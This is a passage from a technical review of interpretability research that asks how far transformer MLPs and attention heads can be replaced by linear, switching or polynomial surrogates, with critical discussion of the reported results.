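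Neighboring regions have similar maps, because crossing one boundary switches a single neuron, which adds or removes one term $v_iw_i^{\top}$. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, therefore propose groups of nearby regions as units of description. They recorded which neurons in GPT-2 small's MLPs were active on each token and clustered the tokens by how many neurons they differed on. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The set of active neurons evidently reflects the tokens' meaning, but one affine map per cluster would not necessarily reproduce the MLP's output.

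### Surrogates with many experts

A mixture of experts is a layer made of many small networks, with a router that activates a few of them for each token. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained such mixtures to imitate the middle MLPs of three models with 70 to 410 million parameters, using about 4 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The mixtures explained more of the output variance than ordinary small MLPs with the same number of active neurons. They had no significant advantage on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real inputs, so the benefit must come from finer structure in the real inputs.

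Boix-Adsera also proves that such a mixture can approximate any linear map if every input combines a few vectors from a fixed dictionary of nearly perpendicular vectors. The mixture in the proof has one single-neuron expert per dictionary vector. A switching surrogate can therefore fit a perfectly linear sublayer well, so a good fit is no evidence that the sublayer itself switches.

The experts in those experiments are small MLPs. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) uses linear experts instead, 21,490 for each MLP in GPT-2 small. In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, these surrogates had a better trade-off between sparsity and next-token loss than transcoders. However, the linear maps act on the outputs of a full layer of 3,072 GELU units, not on the MLP's input. The experts also share one output matrix and differ only in how they rescale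 its 768 outputs. Most of the original nonlinearity therefore remains in the surrogate.

### A gate between one linear map and the MLP

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh uses a single affine map and keeps the original MLP for the tokens that need it. The procedure for each MLP is:

1. Fit the affine surrogate by ridge regression.
2. On new text, compute each token's prediction loss with the surrogate and with the MLP, and record the difference $\delta=L_{\text{lin}}-L_{\text{full}}$.
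3. Label the half of the tokens with the smaller differences "linear" and the rest "MLP". If the surrogate beats the MLP on fewer than 5 percent of tokens, label only the lowest quarter "linear".
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the MLP's input vector. In GPT-2 Medium this gate has 1,025 parameters.
5. On further text, use the surrogate wherever the gate gives "linear" a probability above 0.5, and the MLP everywhere else.

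In GPT-2 Medium, the gates sent 25 to 56 percent of positions to the linear map and raised perplexity by less than 1 percent, but they predicted the labels poorly. Their AUC, the probability that a gate ranks a random "linear" token above a random "MLP" token, was between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

Both results can hold because the distribution of $\delta$ is skewed. At layer 12, the median difference is 0.003 and the 95th percentile is 0.45. Misrouting a typical token does little harm, so a gate does well if it keeps enough of the rare tokens with large differences on the MLP. The labels also make the gates look worse than they are, because splitting at the median puts many tokens with equally negligible differences into opposite classes.

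The skew also makes the 1 percent target easy to meet. If a random share $f$ of tokens goes to the linear map, and each token's loss depends only on its own routing, log perplexity rises by $f$ times its rise under full replacement. Full replacement raises perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, so sending 40 percent of tokens to the linear map at random would raise it by only 0.6 to 1 percent. Balogh does not report this baseline. The last column below gives the derived baseline for the first MLP of four models.

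| Model | Full replacement | Share sent to the linear map | Cost with the best gate | Cost with a coin flip (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.8% | 54% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 16.9% | 18% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5% | 35% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 27.1% | 8% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The gates beat the coin flip in every row, so they do find some of the expensive tokens.

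At 4 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium, the gated model had lower perplexity than the original, by at most 0.10 percent. Balogh takes this as a sign that the MLPs overfit, but the improvements could be due to chance. The evaluation used 12,000 tokens, so if the change in loss has a standard deviation of just 0.1 per token, the standard error is about 0.09 percent. Reporting the best of four gate designs at each layer also favors chance improvements.

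The perplexity increases from changing single layers do not simply add up when several layers are changed together. Balogh estimates that gating 23 layers would reduce the model's computation by about 21 percent, but does not report perplexity with all the gates on. When linear maps replaced layers 4 to 15 together, perplexity rose by 246 percent before any retraining, while the increases from replacing each layer alone would compound to at most 35 percent.

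Retraining recovers much of the loss. Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 with linear maps, fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, and then trained only a set of gates that blend each linear map with its original MLP. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell 17.3 percent, from 22.98 to 19.00. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same compute lowered it by 14.8 percent, and fine-tuning with the linear maps but no gates lowered it by 13.5 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning. The model without the original MLPs did worse than the fine-tuned original, although Balogh concludes that those MLPs were "actively harmful".

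### Token identity and context

Balogh found that thirteen features of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3 percent of the variance in $\delta$. Balogh therefore rejected the explanation that the gates separate function words, such as "the", from content words, as they had at first seemed to do.

Lists of difficult tokens did not transfer between texts either. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh listed 221 tokens whose average $\delta$ exceeded 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. Of the 149 that Balogh could check in other Wikipedia articles, only 32 percent stayed above the threshold, and the linear map did better than the MLP for 27 percent. The token averages in the two samples had a correlation of 0.04. On LAMBADA, a collection of fiction passages, the correlation was −0.06.

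A fixed list of tokens is clearly a bad way to route, but these tests don't rule out some effect of token identity. If $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over ten occurrences has a standard error of 0.06, which is larger than the threshold, so many tokens may have entered the list by chance. Comparing only the selected tokens tends to lower the correlation further.

Balogh also trained separate gates on the token's embedding and on its context, meaning everything that earlier layers had added to the embedding. At the last layer, the context gate had an AUC of 0.605, close to the full gate's 0.609, while the embedding gate had 0.567. At layers 1 and 12, all three were within about 0.01 of one another, so the advantage of context is clear only at the last layer.

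The inputs also did not fall into regions that were safely linear. Balogh sorted them into 20 clusters at each of three layers, and in every cluster the spread of $\delta$ across tokens was much larger than the magnitude of its mean. All clusters shared one affine map. Fitting a separate map to each might work better, although separate polynomial fits to clusters of GPT-2 small's tokens also failed.

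### Routing neurons in GPT-2 small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh looks for the switch among the MLP's neurons. Balogh ranks 500,000 tokens by the size of the nonlinear remainder at layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small, and counts a neuron as active when its output exceeds 0.1. Seven neurons were active on 75 to 99 percent of the most linear quarter of tokens, but on only 16 to 26 percent of the most nonlinear twentieth. Neuron 2123 showed the opposite pattern, and was active on 0.4 percent of the most linear group and 81 percent of the most nonlinear. Balogh calls it the exception handler and treats agreement among the seven as a signal that the token needs little nonlinear processing.

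To test whether the pattern matters for prediction, Balogh set the MLP's whole output to zero for tokens at each level of agreement.

| Active neurons among the seven | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 active | Mean length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
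| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The number of active neurons therefore predicts how much the model relies on this MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on the MLP's nonlinearity, because it deletes the output instead of replacing it with a linear map. The output vector is also almost three times as long when none of the seven neurons are active, so deleting it removes more.

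Two controls test whether the pattern could arise by chance. Among 1,000 random sets of seven often-active neurons and one rarely active neuron, the largest range was 54 points, compared with 94 in the third column. In an untrained GPT-2, neuron 2123 was active on about 78 percent of tokens at every level. Both controls are fairly weak. Balogh chose the real neurons for their large differences between linear and nonlinear tokens but drew the random sets without such a search. The second control is weak because nothing distinguishes neuron 2123 from other neurons before training.

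Balogh also reports that neuron 2123 is 93 to 98 percent mutually exclusive with each of the seven, meaning that of the tokens where at least one neuron in the pair is active, that percentage have only one active. The figure for neurons 2123 and 2 is 95.7 percent, but it would be 89 percent if each neuron kept its activity rate and the two were independent.

Setting neuron 2123 alone to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent at every level, and forcing it on when all seven others were active had no measurable effect. Balogh therefore describes the neuron as diagnostic, not causal. The MLP's formula is consistent with this, since turning off one neuron removes only its own contribution and leaves the other 3,071 unchanged. In the follow-up study, *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) zeroed neuron 2123 together with 19 others that are active on the same kind of token. Perplexity rose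 by 2.1 percent, compared with 16.9 percent when the whole MLP was removed in the earlier study.

### Testing the claim of binary routing

Balogh concludes that the MLP makes a binary decision about which tokens need nonlinear processing. Every ReLU MLP consists of switches in a trivial sense, so the claim is informative only if a few of them determine that decision. A small decision tree using neurons' on-off values classified tokens as needing the MLP or not with 80.7 percent accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer scores 74.7 percent, so the tree removed only about a quarter of that baseline's errors.

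The evidence that on-off values are sufficient has the same weakness. With eight selected neurons, on-off values gave 79.2 percent accuracy and the full activations gave 78.8 percent, but always choosing the more common answer would give about 75 percent. The full activations beat that baseline by so little that reducing them to on-off values could lower accuracy only slightly. When the task was to predict the length of the MLP's output, the full activations explained 36 percent of the variance and the on-off values only 22 percent.

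The definition of "active" is also unsettled. The first study reports that neuron 2123 is above 0.1 on 11.3 percent of tokens, while Balogh's follow-up gives 70.9 percent. The follow-up also counts outputs below −0.1, which may account for some of the gap. But the figures for outputs above 1 also differ, at 6.2 percent in the first study and 11.3 percent in the follow-up, and neither study explains the discrepancy.

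The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but those tests reused the neuron numbers from GPT-2 small, which refer to unrelated neurons in the larger models. An appendix acknowledges this and leaves a proper search to future work, so it is still unknown whether larger models have such neurons. Balogh suggests that limited capacity could explain the difference, because an MLP with 3,072 neurons may lack room for smoother solutions and have to switch sharply. If so, the pattern should be stronger in narrower models and return when wider ones are pruned. In the follow-up, Balogh found no comparable structure in the first 11 layers of GPT-2 small and predicts that deeper models will have it only in their final MLP.

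An earlier study, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gives neuron 2123 a different role, listing it among six "entropy neurons" in the same MLP. These neurons write mostly in directions that barely affect the output of the model's final matrix, which converts the residual stream into a score for each token. They change the length of the residual stream, and the final layer normalization then rescales all the scores together. This makes the model more or less confident while rarely changing its top prediction. At least four of the six (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are also among the 20 neurons in Balogh's follow-up. The overlap supports the view that this group is special, but suggests that it partly adjusts confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium and in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so such neurons are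 not limited to small MLPs.

Confidence may also explain a conflict in Balogh's results. When all seven neurons are active, the MLP lowers the average probability of the correct token, yet removing it on those tokens raised perplexity by 10.1 percent. Both can happen if the MLP makes the model less confident, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. Stolfo and colleagues saw this effect with neuron 2378, which slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented large losses on wrong ones. Balogh proposes skipping the MLP when all seven neurons are active, but this would probably make the model worse by perplexity, the usual measure.

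A direct test of the routing claim would fit a separate affine map at each of the eight levels of agreement and choose the map by counting how many of the seven neurons are active. The rarest level has about 11,000 of the 500,000 tokens, enough to estimate 769 coefficients per output. Whipp's single affine map explains 71 percent of this MLP's output variance. If the eight maps explained much more on held-out tokens, and also more than eight maps chosen by counting other neurons, the seven neurons would identify regions where the MLP is closer to linear.

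## Attention as a linear filter with input-dependent weights

A switching surrogate for an MLP selects one map for each token, whereas an attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors from many positions, with weights that depend on the input. If those weights are held fixed, the head is linear in the vectors.

### A head with its pattern held fixed

At position $i$ a head outputs $h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$. If an investigator records the attention pattern $a_{ij}$ on one text and keeps it fixed while changing the vectors $x_j$, the head is a linear map of the sequence. Doubling every vector then doubles the output, and adding two sequences adds their outputs. A bias on the vectors being averaged adds the same constant to the output for every pattern, because the weights sum to one.

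An attention head is nonlinear only because its attention weights depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues use "QK circuit" for the part of the head that sets these weights and "OV circuit" for the part that determines what the head writes to the residual stream. This division assumes that the inputs are recorded after layer normalization.

In GPT-2 small, freezing the attention pattern also leaves far fewer parameters than the 604 million coefficients of the unrestricted map. A frozen head applies the same matrix $W_{OV}$ at every position, scaled by that position's attention weight. Since $W_{OV}$ has rank at most 64, it can be specified with 98,304 numbers, and the attention weights add 1,024 more.

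### Time-invariant, time-varying and parameter-varying systems

Engineers distinguish linear systems by what their weights depend on. A linear time-invariant filter weights past inputs by their age alone:

$$y(t)=\sum_{\tau}g(\tau)\,u(t-\tau).$$

In a linear time-varying system, the weights also depend on the time $t$, but not on the input. For example, a rocket that burns fuel on a fixed schedule responds differently as it gets lighter. In a linear parameter-varying system, the weights depend on a measured quantity called the scheduling variable. An aircraft's response to its control surfaces, for instance, depends on its airspeed. If the scheduling variable depends on the input, the system is nonlinear despite its linear form, and engineers call it quasi-linear parameter-varying.

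A head whose weights depend only on the distance $i-j$ is time-invariant, except near the start of the window, where fewer positions share the total weight. If the weights depend on both positions but not on the text, the head is time-varying. In general the weights depend on the text, so a head is quasi-linear parameter-varying. Every attention head fits that description, so classifying a head this way doesn't measure how nonlinear it is on real text. That depends on how much the weights vary and how simple a rule can predict them.

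### A ladder of surrogates

An investigator can keep $W_{OV}$ and replace only the attention pattern, starting with the simplest rule. The counts below are for one head with a 1,024-token window.

| Surrogate | What the investigator estimates | What a good fit would show |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-only pattern | 1,024 weights, one per distance | the head acts as a time-invariant filter on this text |
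| Constant average pattern | 524,800 weights, one per pair of positions | the head acts as a linear, time-varying filter on this text |
| Pattern from a few input features | a rule that turns the features into weights | the head is nonlinear only through those features, if the constant pattern fits badly |
| Full head | nothing | nothing, because the fit is exact |

Averaging the recorded patterns gives the constant surrogate. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, show that the average has the smallest expected squared error of any fixed pattern. For a fixed pattern $P$ and the average pattern $\bar A$,

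$$\mathbb{E}\lVert A-P\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert A-\bar A\rVert^2+\lVert P-\bar A\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the pattern across texts, which no choice of $P$ can reduce.

The smallest error in the pattern does not guarantee the smallest error in the output. Write $v_j=W_{OV}x_j$ for the vector that position $j$ contributes. A short least-squares derivation shows that the fixed weights $p_k$ with the smallest output error at position $i$ satisfy

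$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}[v_j\cdot v_k]=\mathbb{E}[v_j\cdot h_i]\quad\text{for every }j .$$

The average pattern solves these equations if the attention weights are uncorrelated with the products $v_j\cdot v_k$. Otherwise, another fixed pattern does better. An unrestricted linear map could do better than any fixed pattern because it can use a different matrix for each position. The constant surrogate's score is therefore a lower bound on the head's linear recoverability.

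### An example with three positions

Suppose positions 1 and 2 each hold a letter and a number. The two letters are A and B in random order, and position 3 holds A or B with equal probability. At position 3, a previous-token head always outputs the number from position 2, while a matching head outputs the number from whichever earlier position has the same letter as position 3. With large enough differences between scores, a softmax can come arbitrarily close to the weights of 0 and 1 that these heads require.

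Suppose the sequence (A, 4), (B, 10) is followed by a third letter, either A or B. The previous-token head outputs 10 in both cases. Its attention pattern is always (0, 1, 0), so the constant surrogate reproduces it exactly. The matching head outputs 4 if the third letter is A and 10 if it is B. Its average pattern over the two cases is (½, ½, 0), so the constant surrogate always outputs 7, which is off by 3 in each case.

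To see what the surrogate misses, code A as 1 and B as −1, and let $l_1$ and $l_3$ be the letters at positions 1 and 3. With numbers $n_1$ and $n_2$, the matching head computes

$$h_3=\tfrac12(n_1+n_2)+\tfrac12\,l_1l_3\,(n_1-n_2).$$

The first term is the constant surrogate. The second multiplies three inputs together and is uncorrelated with each of them, so no linear map of the sequence can outperform the constant surrogate here. If the numbers are independent with mean zero and equal variance, each term accounts for half of the output's variance.

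A third surrogate computes the weights from the letters but ignores their positions. The table gives the share of variance each surrogate explains, derived from the same assumptions.

| Surrogate | Previous-token head | Matching head |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or distance-only pattern | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pattern from letters, ignoring position | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full head | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A feature-based surrogate can therefore do worse than a constant one if it uses the wrong features. The constant surrogate's score on the matching head also depends on the data. With 100 equally likely places for the match, it would explain 1 percent of the variance. With two possible places and the match at position 2 in 90 percent of texts, it would explain 82 percent, even though the head still searches for the match. A good constant fit shows where the head usually attends on a particular kind of text,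 but it doesn't show how that position depends on the input.

### Constant patterns in pretrained encoders

The best-known test of constant attention patterns is PAPA, which Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They studied two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are encoders that read a whole text at once rather than generating it token by token. They averaged each head's attention patterns over unlabeled text and used that average for every input. They then froze the model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six language tasks.

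Using constant patterns in every head lowered scores by an average of 8 percent relative to the unmodified models. Replacing half of the patterns lowered scores little or not at all in almost all cases. Models with higher original scores lost more. Hassid and colleagues take this as a hint that those models make better use of input-dependent attention, but the comparison covers only six models.

Their comparison of different constant patterns in the smaller RoBERTa shows how much the result depends on the task.

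| Pattern in every head | Grammaticality | Sentiment | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, input-dependent | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Constant average | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Preset decay with distance | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Heads deleted | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Even without attention heads, the classifier labels most parts of speech correctly. Across all six tasks, these scores imply that deleting the heads reduces performance by a relative average of about 26 percent, while using constant patterns reduces it by 9 percent. The constant patterns therefore preserve much of what attention contributes, but the 8 percent figure partly reflects tasks that need little attention. The distance-based pattern is also not a fair test of time-invariant filters, because its weights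 follow a preset formula and were not fitted to the heads.

Constant patterns did much more damage to the prediction of missing words, the task these encoders were trained on. Hassid and colleagues report that negative log perplexity fell by 1 to 1.5, which means perplexity rose by a factor of 2.7 to 4.5 if they used natural logarithms. They attribute this to the models' specialization in that task, since ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different task, lost only 0.44. But the result also shows that constant patterns can make word prediction much worse even when they lower classification performance by only 8 percent.

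### Freezing heads in decoder language models

Li and colleagues extended the idea to decoder transformers, which generate text. Halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads, they froze the attention patterns of the 36 heads whose patterns varied least, then continued training the rest of the model. This raised the final perplexity by 0.77 percent, while freezing the patterns of a quarter of the heads after training raised it by 8.2 percent. The larger figure is the better guide to what trained heads compute, because further training lets the rest of the model compensate for the frozen patterns.

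Freezing half of the heads at the midpoint degraded performance by 2.5 percent. In a model with 1 billion parameters, freezing a quarter of the heads degraded performance by 0.51 percent, and freezing half degraded it by 2.0 percent. Li and colleagues also froze heads in Qwen3-4B without further training. Freezing 10 percent of its heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points, and freezing more lowered it further.

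As with MLPs, deletion is a useful control. In a separate set of runs, freezing a quarter of the heads at the midpoint degraded performance by 0.66 percent, and deleting the same heads degraded it by 0.81 percent. For half of the heads, the figures were 2.5 and 3.0 percent. Freezing therefore has a small effect mostly because the retrained model has little need for these heads, not because constant patterns imitate them well.

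The frozen heads spread their attention widely. They gave 19 percent of it to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41 percent for other heads in the same layers, so they were not mainly previous-token heads. The selection score favors heads with widely spread attention because squared differences between many tiny weights are small. Such a head can have low pattern variance even if its weights change considerably in relative terms.

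For these heads, a full table of weights was unnecessary. Li and colleagues fitted

$$p_{ij}\propto\exp\big(\alpha_j+\rho_{i-j}\big),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is a preference for position $j$ and $\rho_{i-j}$ a preference for a distance. This takes two numbers per position in the window, and the final perplexity differed by less than 0.014 percent from that with the full average pattern. The heads had to pass a test of how well this formula fitted them, so the result does not extend to every head.

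### Models trained with fixed patterns from the start

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) tested whether a model can learn to predict text if its attention patterns never depend on the input. They trained decoders of about 500 million parameters with several replacements for attention. In one version, queries and keys came from a fixed passage of text, so the pattern was the same for every input. Another version computed the pattern from the input's token embeddings, without context from earlier layers. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, with the replacement in all layers or in every second layer.

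| Source of the pattern | All layers | Alternate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Current vectors (standard attention) | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| One fixed passage | 79.1 | 38.5 |
| Fixed random vectors | 84.8 | 39.3 |
| Token embeddings of the input | 79.9 | 38.7 |
| No mixing between positions | 993.5 | 45.8 |

Using fixed attention patterns in every layer doubled perplexity, but using them in alternate layers barely raised it. They also outperformed the version with no mixing, so the fixed filters do help. Input-dependent patterns seem necessary only in some layers, provided that the network is trained that way from the start. This does not mean that half of the attention sublayers in an ordinary model are linear, because training can move input-dependent lookup into whichever layers allow it.

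The token-embedding version did no better on WikiText than the fixed-passage version, even though its patterns respond to the input. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a text, it scored 3.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the fixed-passage version and 22.9 percent for standard attention. Token identity alone seems to be a poor scheduling variable for a whole network.

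### Patterns from token identities in trained models

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested a surrogate for attention based on token identity in models trained with ordinary attention. For each pair of common tokens, they measured the average attention a head gives one when the other is the current token. On a new text, they replaced the head's attention weights with these averages, rescaled to sum to one over the tokens present. They also replaced the vector each token contributes with that token's average vector over the corpus. They made these substitutions in every head, at the roughly 65 percent of positions that hold one of the 1,000 most frequent tokens.

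The next table shows the increase in next-token loss, in nats. An increase of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by 2.7. The middle column shows the effect of shuffling the context for the unmodified GPT-2.

| Prompts | GPT-2, surrogate | GPT-2, shuffled context | Gemma-2-2B, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens with a repeated stretch | 9.19 | 7.09 | 14.01 |
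| Five examples of a task, then a new case | 9.90 | 5.86 | 18.02 |
| Random tokens without repetition | −0.82 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The surrogate fails most on prompts that require the model to find an earlier match or infer a rule from examples. A model can continue a repeated sequence using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. The surrogate ignores token order, so it cannot identify the token that followed the match. For the same reason, it cannot reproduce a previous-token head on a single text, as in the three-position example.

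On ordinary text, the unusual weights account for more of the error than the averaged vectors do. Adler and colleagues measured how much the heads' outputs deviated in direction and attributed about 60 percent of that deviation in GPT-2 to the attention pattern. The rest came from contextual information that earlier layers had added to the attended vectors, so part of the 2.36 nats would probably remain even with the correct pattern.

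Training creates this gap. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the substitution changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat during roughly the first 100 steps, while the loss itself fell by more than three nats. At that stage, heads spread their attention almost evenly, so they were close to constant linear filters. The gap grew as induction heads formed. After about 100 billion training tokens, it reached 2.5 to 2.8 nats in the two larger Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, a 12- to 17-fold increase in perplexity.

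### Linear attention is not linear in the input

A large engineering literature replaces softmax attention with "linear attention" to save computation. As *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention* (2025) explains, the method approximates the exponential in the softmax by an inner product of features, $\varphi(q_i)\cdot\varphi(k_j)$. A normalized version of the head then computes

$$h_i=\frac{S_i\,\varphi(q_i)}{z_i\cdot\varphi(q_i)},\qquad S_i=\sum_{j\le i}v_j\,\varphi(k_j)^{\top},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\varphi(k_j).$$

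The sums $S_i$ and $z_i$ have a fixed size and are updated once per token, so the computation grows linearly with the length of the text. Some versions use a series expansion of the softmax for the features. The output is still a nonlinear function of the input, because the queries, keys and values all depend on the input and are multiplied together. Successfully replacing a head this way is therefore evidence that a fixed-size memory is enough, but it doesn't show that the head is a linear filter.

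The reported results vary widely. *SilverSpoon-KD* (2026) describes a version of GPT-2 small that keeps softmax attention for the latest 64 tokens and uses linear attention for older ones. Its perplexity was 53.49, compared with 37.37 for the original, and training it to imitate the original's attention made it worse. In *STILL*, Meng, Huo and colleagues (2026) keep softmax attention for the tokens their method scores as most important, and report that their converted models match or surpass the originals on commonsense and general reasoning tasks. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converts 75 percent of the full-attention layers in Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. All three hybrids retain some softmax attention, so good results could mean that the retained parts do most of the searching.

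### Exact linear maps for a single input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* also freezes the attention pattern to build matrices that reproduce a model's output for one input. The method writes every operation as a matrix $A(x)$ times $x$ and freezes that matrix. In an attention head, it keeps the recorded pattern fixed and treats only the vectors being averaged as variables. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of double precision.

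The agreement follows from the construction. For any function $f$ and any nonzero input $x^*$, the matrix

$$M=\frac{f(x^*)\,x^{*\top}}{\lVert x^*\rVert^2}$$

satisfies $Mx^*=f(x^*)$ exactly, however nonlinear $f$ is. An exact linear map for one input is therefore no evidence of linearity across inputs. The tiny error confirms that the code froze the right terms.

Linearity across inputs requires one matrix to work for many inputs, and this can fail badly for the matching head. A pattern frozen on one text gives the right output for half of the other texts and copies the wrong number for the rest. Under the earlier assumptions, its errors have the same variance as the output, so it explains none of the variance. The average pattern explains half of the variance, although it is not exact for any input.

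*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* shows the same dependence on the input in real models. Its author took the matrix that describes the network up to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the phrase "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's usual vectors. Qwen 3 8B then continued the second phrase with the Golden Gate Bridge. If the matrix were the same for all inputs, the mixing would have changed nothing.

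The matrices can still help explain a single prediction. For 100 short phrases, very few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect, and in the examples shown, some of these directions corresponded to words related to the prompt or the prediction. Those findings depend on which terms the method freezes. The matrix $M$ above is just as exact and always has rank one, so neither exactness nor low rank alone shows that a matrix describes the model's own computation.

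## Polynomial expansions of softmax attention

An attention head whose scores are all equal averages the vectors it attends to, which is a linear operation. A polynomial expansion starts from that average and adds corrections of increasing degree for the differences between the scores. This gives attention the same kind of Volterra kernels as the MLP expansions described earlier.

### The terms of the series

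Take one position with $N$ visible positions, including itself. Let $s_j$ be the scores and $v_j=W_{OV}x_j$ the values, meaning the vectors that the head averages. Multiply every score by a number $t$:

$$h(t)=\frac{\sum_j e^{ts_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{ts_j}} .$$

At $t=0$ every weight is $1/N$, and at $t=1$ this is the actual head. Expanding in powers of $t$ and then setting $t=1$ gives

$$h=\bar v+\frac1N\sum_j(s_j-\bar s)(v_j-\bar v)+\frac1{2N}\sum_j(s_j-\bar s)^2(v_j-\bar v)+\dots,$$

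where the bars denote plain averages over the visible positions. The first term is the average of the values. The second is the covariance between scores and values, which moves the output toward values with above-average scores. Roheda and colleagues derive a series of the same form for the ideal image denoiser, which is also an average with exponential weights.

Each score multiplies two inputs, because $s_j=x_i^{\top}Mx_j$ with $M=W_Q^{\top}W_K/\sqrt{d_h}$. The value supplies a third, so the covariance term is cubic:

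$$\frac1N\sum_j\big(x_i^{\top}Mx_j\big)\,W_{OV}(x_j-\bar x).$$

Each additional power of the scores raises the degree by two, so the series has terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

The two matrices, which take 196,608 numbers for one head, determine the whole cubic kernel, even though there are about $8\times10^{16}$ different products of three inputs at the last position of GPT-2's window. The kernel also does not depend on distance, so a vector 1,000 positions back counts as much as the one just before, unless the vectors themselves carry information about position. By contrast, *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (Mohseni, Duffield and Wong, 2026) builds models of irregularly sampled data using a Volterra series in which each coefficient depends on how far the inputs lie from the output.

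The matching head from the three-position example shows the cubic term at work. Suppose its scores at positions 1 and 2 are $c\,l_1l_3$ and $-c\,l_1l_3$, and ignore its weight on position 3. The covariance term is then

$$\tfrac12\,c\,l_1l_3\,(n_1-n_2),$$

which is the triple product found earlier, with an extra factor $c$. The exact softmax has $\tanh(c)$ in place of $c$.

### Sign symmetry

Without biases, replacing every vector $x_j$ with $-x_j$ leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because each score is a product of two vectors. Every value changes sign, so the output does too. Terms of even degree would not change sign, so all the even-degree kernels are zero. By contrast, the nonlinear terms of a GELU neuron all have even degree when its pre-activation is zero at the mean input.

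If the data contain each input and its mirror image equally often, no product of two inputs is correlated with the output. The best quadratic surrogate is then the same as the best linear approximation, however nonlinear the head is. A RESET test that adds only $\hat y^2$ would miss the nonlinearity for the same reason.

The cube that RESET adds by default may not help, even though it has the right symmetry. For the matching head, the best linear prediction is $\hat y=\tfrac12(n_1+n_2)$, which does not depend on the letters. The product $l_1l_3$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever the numbers are, so the nonlinear remainder is uncorrelated with every function of $\hat y$. This remainder accounts for half of the output's variance, and detecting it requires products of three different inputs.

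Recorded vectors need not be symmetric around zero, even when the head's formula is. For example, if a product of three independent factors, each with mean 1 and variance 1, is expanded around the means, linear terms account for 43 percent of its variance, quadratic terms for 43 percent and the cubic term for 14 percent, so a quadratic surrogate would do well. An investigator should therefore check the average input before assuming that even degrees are useless. A surrogate for attention should include degree three whether or not that average is zero.

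### Biases and position vectors

GPT-2 adds a bias to its queries, keys and values. With $b_Q$ for the query bias, the score becomes

$$s_j=x_i^{\top}Mx_j+\frac{b_Q^{\top}W_Kx_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}+\text{terms that are the same for every }j .$$

Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output. The key bias appears only in terms shared by all scores, so it has no effect on the head, as *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) points out. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) drops the key bias for the same reason. The value bias adds a constant to the output. Only the query bias changes the attention pattern, by raising the scores of some vectors regardless of the current token. Its contribution to the score is linear in $x_j$ and changes sign with the input, which breaks the symmetry. The covariance term then gains a quadratic part, and higher even-degree terms also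 appear.

GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector $p_j$ to each token embedding $e_j$. The head's formula is still symmetric in the sum $e_j+p_j$, but changing the sign of the token part alone leaves $p_j$ as it was. If the investigator treats only the tokens as input, and sets normalization aside, the first layer's score has four parts:

$$e_i^{\top}Me_j+e_i^{\top}Mp_j+p_i^{\top}Me_j+p_i^{\top}Mp_j .$$

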